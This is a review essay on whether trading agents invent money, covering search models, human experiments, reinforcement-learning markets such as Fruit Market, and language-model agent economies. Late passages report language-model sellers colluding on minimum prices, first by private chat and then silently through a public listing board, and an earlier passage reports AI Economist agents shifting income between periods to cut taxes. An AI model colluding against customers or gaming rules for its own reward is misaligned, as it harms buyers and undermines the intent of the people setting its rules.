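If switching has a handling cost of 0.05, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 should clearly switch, but one with a discount factor of 0.1 should keep its own product, even though the medium is ten times as likely to bring the reward at any step. The gain from switching equals the handling cost when the discount factor is about 0.23.

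In the last row, an extremely patient agent also has little reason to switch, because the calculation counts only one reward and such an agent hardly cares when it arrives. If the agent can make another good and start again after each reward, as in the search model, waiting delays all the later rewards too, so even a very patient agent has a reason to trade quickly.

Shinohara (2003), in *Emergence and collapse of money in a trade system*, simulated 20 agents and 20 goods and found that money appeared only in a middle range of discount factors. Each agent made one good and wanted another, and these wants formed a ring, so no two agents could barter directly. The agents learned a value for every good from experience. On its turn, an agent chose, from all the others willing to trade, the one holding the good it valued most. Getting the wanted good brought a reward of 1, and Shinohara fixed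 the value of an agent's own product at 0.1.

With a discount factor of 0.2, every agent held out for the good it wanted, so nobody traded or earned anything. At 0.33, good 8 became money. Agents holding other goods asked for it, and agents holding it asked for various goods. At 0.9, agents asked for many different goods in no clear pattern, which Shinohara calls a reciprocal community. Money appeared only at discount factors between about 0.26 and 0.4.

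Shinohara doesn't derive these limits. The upper limit probably exists because patient agents find too many goods attractive. With a discount factor of 0.9, a good five successful swaps away from the one that earns the reward can still be worth 0.9⁵, or 0.59, far more than the agent's own product. Almost any good then seems worth having, and demand doesn't concentrate on one. With a factor of 0.33, a good only three swaps away is worth at most 0.04, and the agent would rather keep what it made.

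The range from 0.26 to 0.4 is specific to this model. Marimon and colleagues' agents didn't discount at all and still made a token circulate, and some of Duffy's did well with cloth at a discount factor of 0.9. But the result is a reason not to assume that more patient agents are always more likely to end up with a currency. A designer can easily test several discount factors.

### The start-up problem

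So far the medium's chance, p, has been fixed at 0.2, but it depends on how many traders accept the medium. If nobody accepts it and it has no other use, p and the medium's value are both zero. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 would then lose 0.15, plus the handling cost, by trading its own product for the medium.

Suppose p is 0.2 when everyone accepts the medium and falls in proportion when fewer do. With the handling cost of 0.05, switching is worthwhile only if p is above 0.028, which means that about 14% of traders must already accept the medium. If learners refuse it by default but accept it at random 5% of the time to explore, p is 0.01, and the medium is worth 0.09 to an agent, against 0.17 for its own product. The learners will correctly conclude that the medium isn't worth having, and longer training won't change that as long as the other agents behave the same way.

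The three-good game mostly avoids this problem, because Bs want cloth whether or not anyone treats it as money. The experiments on As therefore test whether people will accept a costly good in order to trade it for the one they want, which is easier than starting a convention that works only if others join in.

Four goods are enough to cause the problem. Suppose Bs now want eggs, and a fourth kind of trader, D, makes eggs and wants cloth. An A can still buy cloth from a C, but a B can use cloth only to buy eggs from a D. An A can spend cloth only if Bs accept it as money, and Bs can get cloth for their bread only if As have already started to carry it.

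Nioche, Garcia and colleagues (2019), in *Coordination over a unique medium of exchange under information scarcity*, tested both cases. They removed storage costs and set up a separate market for each pair of goods. Each player made 50 attempts to trade and was told only whether each one succeeded. The researchers compared groups with equal numbers of each kind of player to groups whose mix favoured one good as the medium of exchange.

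In the three-good version, which had 66 players, the favourable group contained 18 As, 9 Bs and 9 Cs. These numbers suit using cloth as money because, at every step, half of the As can buy it from the Cs while the other half spend it with the Bs, so everyone has a partner. The As tried to get cloth significantly more often in this group than in the one with ten of each kind.

The four-good version had 100 players, and the favourable group had twice as many As and Bs as Cs and Ds. In simulations with programs that learned by trial and error, both As and Bs used cloth significantly more often in the favourable group, but people did not. Programs with settings fitted to these people's choices didn't either, so trial and error can work in this game, but not the way these people did it.

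Nioche and colleagues think the extra good made coordination much harder, and they mention a possible bias towards direct trade. Another likely reason is that As and Bs depend on each other. None of this is firmly established, because each condition had only one group of people. Players in the same market affect one another, so the 28 As in the three-good comparison are closer to two independent observations than to 28. The four-good result for As also narrowly missed significance (p = 0.056).

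### What can break the deadlock

The most reliable way to start a currency is probably to give agents a reason to take the object even if nobody else will. In the token experiments by Duffy and Ochs and by Marimon and colleagues, agents took the token because it cost the least to store. Once many were carrying it, they could also spend it. Prisoners' mackerel began similarly, because at least a few people wanted to eat it. A simulation in which storage is free and nobody wants more than one good lacks most of these reasons, so a token is less likely to become currency there, however useful it would be.

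Copying can also help, as Menger expected. Erdem Başçı, whose work Duffy summarises, let some of the programs in a population of 60 choose rules by how well they had worked for the whole population. This alone did not noticeably speed up the acceptance of cloth, and neither did a smaller difference in storage costs. With both changes, the As learned to accept cloth within 1,000 rounds in up to 89% of runs. When the difference in storage costs was small enough, Sylvie Staudinger got the same result with a genetic algorithm, which also spreads successful strategies from agent to agent. Agents that learn entirely alone lack this help. But if many agents share a single set of rules, as in the classifier systems, a lucky discovery by one changes the behaviour of all of them at once.

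The obvious remedy is more exploration, but it only works if agents accept the medium at random often enough. In the example above, agents learn to avoid the medium when random acceptance is 5%, but would learn to use it at 20%, which is above the threshold. Many designers reduce exploration as training goes on. This doesn't matter once a currency is established, but a currency that hasn't started before the rate drops too low may never start.

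Timing mattered for people too. In *Experimental Evidence on the Essentiality and Neutrality of Money*, Duffy and Puzzello had groups trade both with and without worthless tokens. Tokens made people better off when they were available from the start, but not when the experimenters introduced them by surprise after a group had traded for a while without them, presumably because habits from the first part of the session carried over. The finding is mildly reassuring for designers who worry that an established barter system will suddenly develop a currency.

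Finally, traders may already know how to use a good as money. Hazlett (2003), in *A Search-Theoretic Classroom Experiment with Money*, adapted Ochs and Duffy's experiment for the classroom and reports that students spontaneously start using one of the goods as a medium of exchange once they see the benefit. Like the prison camps, this is better evidence about agents that have read about money than about agents that start with no knowledge of it.

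### How much the models build in

Critics have complained that many models of the origin of money assume what they set out to explain. Shinohara cites the objection that programming agents to consider how marketable a good is begs the question. Shinohara's own agents learn only what each good has been worth to them, but they can search the whole market for willing partners on every turn, which makes finding one much easier.

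The other studies also help their learners. Duffy's programs decide only whether to accept the good they neither make nor want, so half of the possible answers lead to indirect exchange. Nioche and colleagues' programs evaluate a detour by adding up the expected waits for its two trades. They have to learn how long each wait is, but the idea of buying something to sell it is built in. The model that best fitted people's choices in Lefebvre and colleagues' experiment requires information about what a different good would have earned in a trade that failed. The human players had instructions, a short list of goods and a simple way to accept or refuse.

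Marimon and colleagues' agents had perhaps the least help, since they even had to learn what to eat. They still learned to use both the token and the good with the lowest storage cost as money. But when theory predicted that a good with a higher storage cost would serve as money, their rules led them to eat it instead of trading it.

The models can still be useful to a designer, because real systems also build in some of the options and information agents have. If agents choose from a menu that includes every possible swap and can see what others are asking for, Shinohara's simulation may be a fair comparison. If they have to discover that they can keep a good they don't want, the classifier systems are a closer match, and a currency is less likely to appear unless it also costs little to store.

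## What deep reinforcement learning agents have done

A deep reinforcement learning agent chooses its actions with a neural network. Training adjusts the network so that rewarded actions become more likely. The network can take in a picture of the agent's surroundings and choose from dozens of actions, so researchers can place agents in a world where they have to find goods, carry them and meet a partner before they can trade. An agent that starts with random behaviour has much to learn before it can invent a currency in such a world, because it first has to discover barter.

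### Learning to barter in Fruit Market

In *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Johanson, Hughes and colleagues (2022) describe Fruit Market, a DeepMind simulation with two goods and no currency. They deliberately left money out because they regarded it as human knowledge that the agents should not be given. They hoped that agents in later versions with more goods might adopt one good as money.

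Ten players spend 1,000 steps on a map of apple and banana trees. Five are Apple Farmers, who can pick ripe apples immediately but have only a 5% chance per step of picking ripe bananas. They earn 8 points for eating a banana and 1 for eating an apple. For the five Banana Farmers, the two fruits are swapped. Players lose a quarter of a point for each tile they walk, and after 30 steps without eating they lose a point per step until they eat. When an Apple Farmer carrying apples meets a Banana Farmer carrying bananas, each has the fruit the other prefers, which economists call a double coincidence of wants.

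To trade, a player picks one of 18 offers, such as "give 2 apples for 1 banana", which cover every combination of up to three of each fruit. A 19th action cancels the offer. Other players can see an offer from up to four tiles away. When two nearby offers are compatible, meaning that each gives at least what the other asks for, the software immediately swaps the fruit in a single step, so neither player can take the other's fruit without giving up their own. The most generous offers get priority.

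Johanson and colleagues trained 16 agents at a time, each with its own network, for an average of 800 million steps. The agents learned to trade early on. Apple Farmers grew apples and ate bananas, and Banana Farmers did the opposite. When apple and banana trees were equally common, the agents moved from swapping one fruit for one to three for three, which needs fewer trades. When apple trees were twice as common, they settled on three apples for two bananas.

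The agents did not have to choose these prices, since even the worst offer, three of one's own fruit for one of the other, turns 3 points into 8. Yet when the researchers varied the number of trees from a fifth of the normal level to five times it, apples generally cost more if they were scarce or bananas were plentiful. Changes in taste had less effect. Making apples up to five times as rewarding for Banana Farmers raised neither the price of apples nor the number grown.

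The researchers could also set the price by adding a trading post that always bought and sold at a fixed rate. While the post stood among the trees, agents used its rate even when trading with one another, at rates up to three to one. Once it was far outside the growing area, they mostly went back to trading one for one.

### Agents who bought in order to sell

Another map had an apple-rich region, a mixed region and a banana-rich region in a row, with four players in each. Players could trade across the thin walls between regions but could not cross them. An apple came to trade for fewer bananas in the apple-rich region than in the banana-rich region. Players in the middle did well just by growing fruit and trading it with their neighbours. When Johanson and colleagues removed three quarters of the trees in the middle, about half of the players there became merchants.

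An Apple Farmer in the middle could now buy three apples on one side for a banana, then sell two of them on the other side for three bananas, ending up with three bananas and an apple. The agent first had to give up a banana worth 8 points for apples worth 3. The merchants bought about half of their stock. They earned 22% more (Apple Farmers) or 32% more (Banana Farmers) than agents in the same position who sold mainly what they grew. That comparison rests on only eight agents from one training run, but merchants also appeared when the researchers removed nine tenths of the trees.

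This is indirect exchange, because the merchant accepts apples it has little use for to trade them to someone else. The apples are still not money, because they go to Banana Farmers, who eat them, and most players never accept a fruit just because others will take it. The merchants also solve a different problem from the one in the circle of As, Bs and Cs. Without the walls, growers from the two ends of the map could meet and swap directly, whereas an A and a B cannot make a deal even when they are standing next to each other.

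That problem never comes up with only two goods, because every useful trade is apples for bananas. The agents adopted neither fruit as a common standard of value, but they didn't need one. Fruit Market is therefore good evidence on whether such agents can learn to barter, but it provides very little evidence on whether they would invent money if barter were difficult.

### What the designers had to supply

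Johanson and colleagues also changed the simulation to see which features the agents needed.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| "Drop" or "give" actions instead of offers | Agents almost immediately stopped using them |
| No penalty for hunger | Virtually no trade |
| No penalty for hunger, and farmers can pick only their own crop | Trade, but it started later |
| Offers must match exactly | Little or no trade in 4 of 14 runs, and erratic prices |
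| Agents build up offers one fruit at a time | Trade in only 4 of 14 runs |
| Walking costs a full point per tile | Very little trade |
| An older learning algorithm | No trade, and at least half the agents never learned to feed themselves |

The result for "drop" and "give" matters most here. Two agents could in principle trade by each putting a fruit on the ground and picking up the other's. But an agent that drops an apple gains nothing unless its partner has already learned to respond, and the partner has no reason to learn this until another agent responds to it. In the short run, either agent does better by picking up the apple and eating it. With an atomic swap, two agents that happen to make compatible offers are both rewarded the first time.

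Atomic swaps, which a designer may add to prevent cheating, also made trade learnable for agents that started from scratch. A barter-only rule that enforces these swaps therefore removes one of the main obstacles to indirect exchange, which consists of two such swaps in a row.

The hunger penalty gave Apple Farmers a reason to grow apples and keep a few spare. Without it, agents that had learned fruit was good to eat ate it at once and had none left when they tried the trading actions, and Apple Farmers spent much of their time slowly picking bananas for themselves. The classifier systems had much the same problem, because they ate the good they should have passed on. A token with no use avoids this problem because agents can't eat it.

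The list of possible offers would become a problem in a market with more goods. If players may offer up to three units of one good for up to three of another, two goods need 18 offers, but ten goods need 10 × 9 × 9 = 810. Building offers one unit at a time would keep the list short, but the agents rarely learned to do it. Letting the other nine goods trade only against apples would reduce the list to 2 × 9 × 9 = 162 offers, but it would also make apples the currency before training began.

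### Trade without a swap action

A year later, agents did learn to trade by dropping food. In *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Garbus and Pollack (2023) put four agents on a small grid with fruit on one side and greens on the other. Agents could move, pick up food and put down half a unit at a time. At each step, they automatically ate a tenth of a unit of whatever they carried. An agent earned 1 point for a step in which it ate both foods and 0.1 for a step in which it ate only one.

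Days and nights each lasted 24 steps. At night, agents lost up to 10 points per step unless they were near a campfire in the middle of the map. In practice, an agent could gather one kind of food by day, then had to spend the night in a three-by-three square with the other agents, where it had nothing to do.

For about 55,000 rounds of training, the agents gathered food, sat by the fire and did not trade. Then they began to trade tiny amounts, and eventually they formed two pairs. Partners stood a cell apart, each dropped half a unit, and they swapped places to collect what the other had left. Anyone who had stopped the training after 50,000 rounds would have concluded that these agents could not learn to trade.

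The agents had also learned to protect themselves. Garbus and Pollack took control of individual agents and tried to take a partner's food without giving anything in return. In every pair, the partner took back its offer in time. When the researchers controlled an outsider instead, they stole from seven of the eight pairs.

To explain the difference from Fruit Market, Garbus and Pollack point to the campfire, which repeatedly brought the same agents together with time to spare. An agent that happened to drop food could then get something back from the same partner and learn that dropping food was worthwhile. When Garbus and Pollack reduced the night penalty to 3 or removed it, agents gave away some surplus food but seldom got anything in return. Longer training is unlikely to explain the difference, because 55,000 rounds of 2,000 steps come to roughly 110 million steps, far fewer than Fruit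 Market's agents had.

That test changed two things at once, because a weaker penalty also let agents stay out and gather both foods for themselves. The slow, automatic eating probably helped too, because these agents, unlike the farmers in Fruit Market, could not eat all their food as soon as they got it and so always had some left to trade.

The agents' trading was more like an arrangement between regular partners than a market. When Garbus and Pollack kept an agent's usual partner away from the fire, it sometimes traded normally with another agent and sometimes not at all. Prices did not respond to scarcity either. Even with six units of one food to four of the other, the agents ended up swapping about one for one. Like the human players who kept the same partner throughout, these agents would probably have had little use for a token.

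In one of the first five training runs, two agents shared a patch of fruit, which left one of them without a trading partner. A third agent learned to drop some greens for the agent left out, and then traded with the other while the left-out agent collected them. When the researchers stopped the third agent from dropping greens, the left-out agent stood in the way and blocked the trade. The agents had no language and no way to make a promise, but the greens worked as a side payment for staying away, though they would have appeared as a gift in a log of swaps.

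### Tokens and gifts from the designer

Many other experiments give agents something to pay with, but it can circulate as a currency only if the recipient can spend it. *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lupu and Precup, 2020) gives agents an action that adds to another agent's reward. The gift's value is built in, and the agents learn when to give it. The recipient benefits immediately and has nothing to pass on, so the gift works as an incentive but cannot circulate.

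The same is true of the tokens in *Emergent Cooperation from Mutual Acknowledgment Exchange* (2022), by Phan and colleagues. An agent that is doing at least as well as it expected sends its neighbours a token that counts as reward, and they reply with a positive or negative token. The researchers programmed this exchange, while the agents learned how to act in the underlying game. The agents cooperated more, but they had no reason to save tokens or accept them as payment.

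Balances that last from one turn to the next are closer to money. In *History Matters* (2026), two simple learners took turns deciding whether to help each other, and helping slightly reduced the helper's reward. Without money, neither ever helped. When the system also let them transfer units of money, they learned within 5,000 training episodes that the one who needed help should pay one unit and the other should then help. Because they alternated strictly, the one who paid could expect to earn the unit back on the next turn.

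Flynn (2023) found in *Learning to Use Money through Reinforcement Learning* that learners with simple tables of scores could also swap food for worthless tokens in groups of four and eight, but not in a pair. In each meeting, one agent was hungry and the other had food it did not need, so they could not barter. Like the human subjects with tickets, these learners discovered how to use a token but did not have to choose it from many objects.

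### Conventions and loopholes

Populations of trained agents can settle on conventions, which matters here because which good becomes money is partly a matter of convention. In *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences* (2020), Köster and colleagues trained agents that had to coordinate to do well but preferred different outcomes. The agents established conventions and sometimes switched between them, and some accepted an outcome they did not prefer.

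A convention can also favour one side. In a version of Fruit Market, Johanson and colleagues let players accept the best nearby offer with a single action. In all 14 runs, one kind of farmer ended up making every offer and the other kind only accepted, although anyone could have done either. The price always moved in favour of the farmers who made the offers. With equal numbers of trees, Banana Farmers earned almost 1,500 points per game and Apple Farmers just over 1,000. The growers of the scarcer fruit usually made the offers, so the choice of side was not entirely arbitrary.

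Köster and colleagues later studied pointless rules in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022). Agents gathered berries, one kind of which was poisonous but took effect only after a delay. The simulation marked anyone who ate a forbidden berry and rewarded others for punishing them. Forbidding a harmless berry as well helped agents learn to enforce and obey the rule against the poisonous one, apparently because it gave them more practice. Trained agents can therefore keep up a rule that has no purpose. But the researchers chose the rule and rewarded agents for enforcing it, whereas agents using an unofficial currency would have to start it themselves.

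Agents are better at finding loopholes they can use alone. In the AI Economist, a simulation that Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2020, agents gather wood and stone, build houses and trade through a central market. The simulation has a built-in currency. Agents earn coins for building and are also rewarded for holding them. A second program, the planner, sets income taxes to balance equality against productivity.

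The agents learned to reduce their taxes by alternating between high and low incomes, which works when the tax rate falls as income rises. Suppose the rate is 50% on the first 10 coins in each period and 20% on the rest. An agent that earns 10 coins in each of two periods pays 5 + 5 = 10 coins in tax. An agent that earns nothing in the first period and 20 coins in the second pays 5 + 2 = 7. An agent can discover this without knowing what a tax is, because changing when it works brings more reward.

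A designer should expect trained agents to exploit a barter-only rule in similar ways if a single agent can profit by acting alone. Starting a currency is harder than moving one's own income from one period to another, because it depends on other agents accepting cloth as money. The AI Economist also made its market easier to learn by training one network for all the agents, much as the classifier systems shared their rules.

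### Whether any of them invented money

None of these experiments showed a general medium of exchange arising among deep reinforcement learning agents under a barter-only rule. The Fruit Market and campfire agents learned to barter, and some Fruit Market agents became merchants. The researchers had supplied any tokens or coins that agents used to pay.

Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 also starts with money or a financial market in place. In *Adopting AI Technologies without Traps* (2026), agents already hold a currency, and the model describes what share of it they spend with each supplier. *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning for Liquidity Games* (2026) trains agents to trade bonds under different rules for matching offers. Chen, Cont and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning in a monetary model*, use neural networks to represent people who learn to manage their finances.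 *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the household's objective in an earlier version of that model, where each period's payoff is

u(consumption) + v(real money held) − w(work)

The middle term rewards the household for holding money, whether or not anyone would accept it in trade. This kind of model can be useful for studying inflation or interest rates, but it assumes that households value money, and a designer who allows only barter wants to predict whether they will.

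The lack of a positive result is weak evidence that deep learners can't invent money, because the best-known barter experiments used only two goods. A proper test needs at least three goods, and agents should rarely meet a partner who both has what they want and wants what they have, so that barter works poorly. The test should also let agents keep goods they don't want to consume, and train them for long enough, since the campfire agents didn't trade for most of their early training.

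*Money as a Medium of Exchange*, an online notebook, sets up a more direct test by putting agents modelled on AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, into the circle of As, Bs and Cs. Each kind of trader has small neural networks and plans ahead by simulating what might happen after each choice. The question is whether these agents will use the good with the lowest storage cost as money, and whether they can discover the value of a useless token.

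The design helps the agents a lot. When they plan, they assume that they will eat the good they want and keep the others, so they can't make the classifier systems' mistake of eating the cloth. They also assume that any trade they propose has at least a 10% chance of acceptance, even if nobody has ever accepted one like it. The programmer added this minimum to stop the agents from giving up on trade, but it also spares them the worst of the start-up problem, since they always expect some chance that another agent will take a token.

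## What language-model agents have done

Unlike the learners in the trading games, language-model agents already know what money is. Acting on that knowledge as a group is harder. The agents have to settle on one object, and then each has to give up something useful for it, expecting the others to accept it in trade.

### Promises that never became money

Rohit and Imas ran the most direct test in *Will money still exist in the agentic economy?* They began with the idea that AI agents might not need money. People need it largely because nobody can keep track of what everyone else has and wants, but agents can process far more information than people.

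In Rohit and Imas's experiment, N agents traded N goods. Each agent started with its own good and succeeded if it got the one other good it wanted. The game lasted several rounds, and each agent could take one action per round, written in a fixed format that software could read. The researchers tried four arrangements.

| Arrangement | What it added | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Barter | Nothing | Worked in very small groups, but success fell below 50% by 8 to 12 agents |
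| Central planning | A hub that could see the whole market | Slightly better than barter |
| Credit | Agents could give one another IOUs | Some trades went through, but not reliably or at scale |
| Money | An exchange that took bids and offers | 100% success, and much faster |

In conversation, the agents all recognised that it would be smart to turn the IOUs into money, but they never did. Rohit and Imas concluded that agents lack the human instinct for turning promises into money. They think an economy of agents needs institutions designed from above, such as marketplaces, payment systems and reputations.

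How far that conclusion holds depends on what the game required of the agents, and some of this can be worked out by hand.

### What eight agents had to do

Suppose each agent held one unit of its good. Two agents can't both end up with the same unit, so the exchange could reach 100% only if exactly one agent wanted each good. The agents' wants would then form one or more circles like that of A, B and C.

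If the wants are otherwise random, very few agents can barter directly. Each agent wants the good of one other agent, and the chance that the other agent wants its good in return is about one in eight with eight agents and one in twelve with twelve. A success rate anywhere near 50% would mean that the agents were already doing a fair amount of indirect exchange, or that their wants matched more often than random wants would.

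Everyone else has to trade indirectly. In a circle of eight, one agent can get everyone the good they want by swapping its own good with the agent who wants it, swapping what it receives with the agent who wants that, and so on round the circle. This takes seven swaps, and along the way the agent holds six goods it has no use for, one after another. If an offer and its acceptance each take one round, the seven swaps take 14 rounds.

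Using one good as money takes just as many swaps. If the agents choose cloth, the single unit of cloth passes from its first owner through six agents who don't want it to the one who does, which is again seven swaps. Six agents each hold an unwanted good once, instead of one agent holding six in turn. Cloth would have made a poor currency in this game because there was only one piece, so only one agent at a time could have spent it.

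Agents who know everyone's wants can do much better than either. Add a fourth trader, D, to the original circle, so that C wants eggs and D has eggs and wants apples. In the first round, B and D swap bread for eggs, though neither wants what it receives. In the second, A gives D apples for the bread, while B gives C the eggs for cloth. All four then have what they wanted. This method needs at most two rounds for a circle of any size if agents can pair off and swap at the same time, and no good has to serve as money.

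That makes the result for central planning the most puzzling in the table. If the planner could see everything and the agents followed its instructions, it should have succeeded every time. Rohit and Imas take its poor results as a sign that a hierarchy without a common unit of account isn't enough. It seems more likely that the planner planned badly or that the agents failed to carry out the plan within the rules. Either problem would have worsened the results for barter and credit too.

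They attribute the failure of barter to the number of possible pairs, which grows with the square of the number of agents, and the number of possible group deals, which grows even faster. But eight agents make only 28 pairs and 12 make 66, few enough for a language model to handle. Once the wants are public, an agent can also find a circular trade among eight agents without searching all 5,040 possible circles. It can look up who has the good it wants, then who has the good that agent wants, and so on, completing the circle in eight steps. So the agents either didn't get the information into one place or couldn't act on it when they had it.

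Time may also have mattered, although Rohit and Imas write that the agents had no real shortage of it. One action per round is a tight limit for agents who must find a partner, make an offer, wait for an answer and start again if the answer is no. An agent that spends a round arguing that everyone should accept cloth may also miss the chance to trade in that round.

### Why nobody needed to pass on an IOU

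Credit could have solved this game in a single round. In the circle of four, B gives A bread for A's IOU, C gives B cloth for B's, D gives C eggs for C's, and A gives D apples for D's. Everyone then has what they wanted, owes one debt and is owed another. If all the IOUs are for the same amount, the debts cancel out around the circle without a third party having to accept any of the IOUs.

The IOUs would have become money only if the agents had traded one at a time, with B passing A's promise on to C, and C passing it on to D, who could collect the apples. We can conclude less from their failure to do this than it might seem, because they also failed at a simpler kind of credit that didn't require promises to circulate.

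Agents in the game had little reason to accept promises as payment. The risk of losing future trade usually keeps people from breaking promises, and so sustains credit, but each agent wanted only one thing and had no reason to trade again after getting it. A promise still outstanding when the game ended was also worthless to its holder. Because each agent needed to succeed only once, a habit of accepting something as payment had no time to spread, whereas traders in the search model and prisoners in Radford's camp kept returning to the market.

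The experiment is therefore a fair test of whether language-model agents will agree on a currency through discussion before trading starts, which should be their advantage over other learners, but it tells us little about the slower process of copying that Menger described.

The result also doesn't seem to show that agents lack a human instinct. The experiment had no human group for comparison, and people have not done especially well at similar tasks. In the laboratory games, players in A's position usually accepted cloth well under half the time, even when accepting it was the best strategy. Eight human strangers with one action per round might also have ended up with many worthless promises.

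The exchange gave agents a common unit for their bids and offers, and it also removed the need to find one another, so either or both changes could explain its success. In the run with eight agents, the hub received 23 messages and sent 23, or about three each way per agent, and prices stayed fixed throughout. If every good costs the same and every agent sells one and buys one, each agent's balance ends where it began. A clearinghouse that matched what agents had with what they wanted would have produced the same allocation without money, much as kidney exchange programmes do. Separating the two causes would require one version with central matching and no money, and another with tokens that agents had to spend with partners they found themselves.

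### Why a name is easier to agree on

Groups of language models can settle on conventions without a leader. *Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) describes a study by Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, published in *Science Advances*, in which populations of agents played a naming game. An agent earned a reward if it picked the same name as its partner. The agents converged on shared names.

Agents can settle on a shared name in the naming game much more easily than they can settle on a currency. An agent in the naming game has to pick some name, so the most popular one is always the best choice, however small its lead. If 5% of the population uses one name and every other name has a smaller share, an agent should still pick the leading name, which adds to its lead.

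A trader offered a token can refuse it and keep its own good. In the search model's example, acceptance had to pass 10% before it began to grow on its own, so 5% support can be enough to start a name spreading but too little to keep a currency from dying out.

The timing of the reward also differs. Two agents that pick the same name are both rewarded immediately, so they learn something from every meeting about what others are doing. An agent that accepts cloth has to wait for its reward and may never get it.

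Agents that run on the same model tend to make the same choices, which gives them an advantage in getting a currency started. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes thirty agents that began building a game at the same moment. Eighteen of them chose the same name, "mvp-game-loop", for their branch of the code. If 60% of the agents in a market independently picked the same good as money and were willing to accept it, acceptance would start far above the 10% threshold. The learners in the earlier experiments had no comparable head start.

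That comparison is weakest on willingness, because an agent gives up nothing by adopting a branch name. Thinking alike can also hinder indirect exchange, which requires agents to do different things. In the circle of four, B and D had to take goods they didn't want while A and C waited. If all four reason that someone else should go first, nobody trades, and if all four try to be the middleman, their offers won't match. Anthropic saw a similar failure in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. The agents could talk to one another, yet they all adopted the same strategy, betrayed each other at the same moment and lowered everyone's score.

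Baronchelli reports that a population of agents could develop a strong preference for one name even when no agent showed that preference on its own. The good that one agent says it would use as money may therefore differ from the one a hundred agents would use together.

### Pooling what each agent knows

The agents in Rohit and Imas's experiment may have failed to pool their information, as other groups of agents have. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favored the worse option, and each of the deciding facts was known to only one agent. A single agent given all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Across 400 groups per model, groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups running on the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time.

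A barter circle has a similar structure. It is easy to solve for anyone who knows what every agent wants, but each agent starts out knowing only its own wants. If poor pooling of this information held the traders back, stronger models may get much better at barter and so have less need for a currency. They might equally get better at agreeing on one.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for barter. Employees at six offices each brought a book to give away and chatted briefly with Claude about their reading. Each person's agent then went onto an open trading floor to pitch to and haggle with other people's agents. The aim was for everyone to go home with a book they would enjoy. According to Anthropic, the agents traded well, and the market fell short mainly because the agents had too little information about the people they represented.

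Participants ranked ten books, and each agent's ranking agreed with its person's on an average of 61% of pairs. That is about 27 of the 45 possible pairs, compared with 22 or 23 by guessing. If two agents swap books because each thinks its person will prefer the other's book, and each has a 61% chance of being right, both people gain in only 37% of such swaps, assuming the agents' mistakes are unrelated. The real figure may well be higher, because agents presumably traded when the difference between the books seemed large. A currency would not fix this, because it would make it easier for agents to get the books they were looking for without improving their knowledge of what their people wanted.

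Books are also much easier to barter than the goods in Rohit and Imas's game, because a reader can be happy with many different books. If ten people each hold one book and rank all ten at random, any two of them would both gain from a swap one time in four, which makes about 11 of the 45 possible pairs. If each person wanted only one particular book, there would be about half a pair on average. Swapping in pairs can still miss gains that a three-way trade would allow, but agents with broad tastes have far less reason to take something they don't want. Even if they trade well without a currency, the same agents might still need one if their wants were narrow.

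### What agents can arrange on a public board

Agents can coordinate without a private conversation. Anthropic put between three and eight agents into a pricing game where all of them bought at the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. In theory, sellers in such a game undercut one another until there is almost no profit left. Suppose three sellers pay 10 for an item, charge 15 and split 30 customers equally. Each makes 5 on 10 sales, or 50. A seller who drops the price to 14.99 takes all 30 customers and makes about 150, until the others cut their prices too.

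With a private channel, the agents began to collude. One said in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. After Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny, using the public board where they listed their goods.

Fierce competition also drives identical sellers to the same price, though a much lower one, so matching prices alone don't prove collusion. Anthropic does class the behaviour as collusion. Either way, the agents were reading one another's listings closely and adjusting to them without sending anyone a message.

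A barter market needs some way to post offers, and those offers are enough to show agents that a good is becoming money. If several agents who have no use for cloth advertise that they will take it, everyone who reads the board can see that cloth is easy to pass on. The notice boards in Radford's camp had much the same effect once prisoners began to post their prices in cigarettes. Removing chat from a trading system therefore makes it harder for agents to propose a currency or write IOUs, but they can still notice a currency emerging.

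The pricing agents had an easier task than agents that must invent a currency, because they already had a common unit for comparing offers and could copy a rival's price in one step without having to trust the rival. The experiment is better evidence of how little communication agents need than of how they would use it in a market without prices.

### Economies that began with money

Most simulated economies of language-model agents start with money, so they can't show whether agents would have created it. They do provide some evidence of how agents treat a currency that already exists.

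In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), which preceded the book swap, agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees, each with a budget of $100. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, haggling in ordinary language with no set procedure. They could also barter. One agent looking for a bicycle offered up to $100 and suggested adding some Halloween decorations or paintings, but the final deal was for $65. Two other agents arranged for one person to spend a day with another's dog for free. The dollars were only entries in a record during the experiment, but that was enough to support an active market. Anthropic settled up afterwards with gift cards, adding what each person had earned and subtracting what they had spent.

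Agents may earn money more readily than they spend it. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) simulated a lakeside district of Pokhara, Nepal, with 100 agents who worked shifts, ran businesses and bought food in rupees. In some runs, 20 agents chosen at random received a grant of 5,000 rupees. Thirteen simulated days later, 96.7% of the grant money remained. Agents with grants had spent about 2,096 rupees each over that period, and the others about 1,896. The difference of about 200 rupees was 4% of the grant and could have been due to chance. People typically spend 20% to 50% of a windfall.

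This would be a serious weakness in a currency, because an object stops circulating if every agent accepts it and then keeps it. That happened when human players were paid to hold tokens and hoarded them. But the Pokhara agents still paid for ordinary purchases, and may have had nothing else they wanted to buy. An agent that still lacks the good it wants has a much stronger reason to trade away its cloth.

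Regmi and colleagues also found that agents seldom used some of their options. Business owners could change their prices at any time but did so only about 18 times in a run of some 28,000 actions, and 0.3% of the 3,981 menu items ever changed price. Invitations to talk failed 94% to 97% of the time, while economic actions such as buying food succeeded about 96% of the time. Agents that can't start a conversation have little chance of negotiating a currency, and agents won't necessarily try an IOU button, or a good that would make excellent money, just because it is available.

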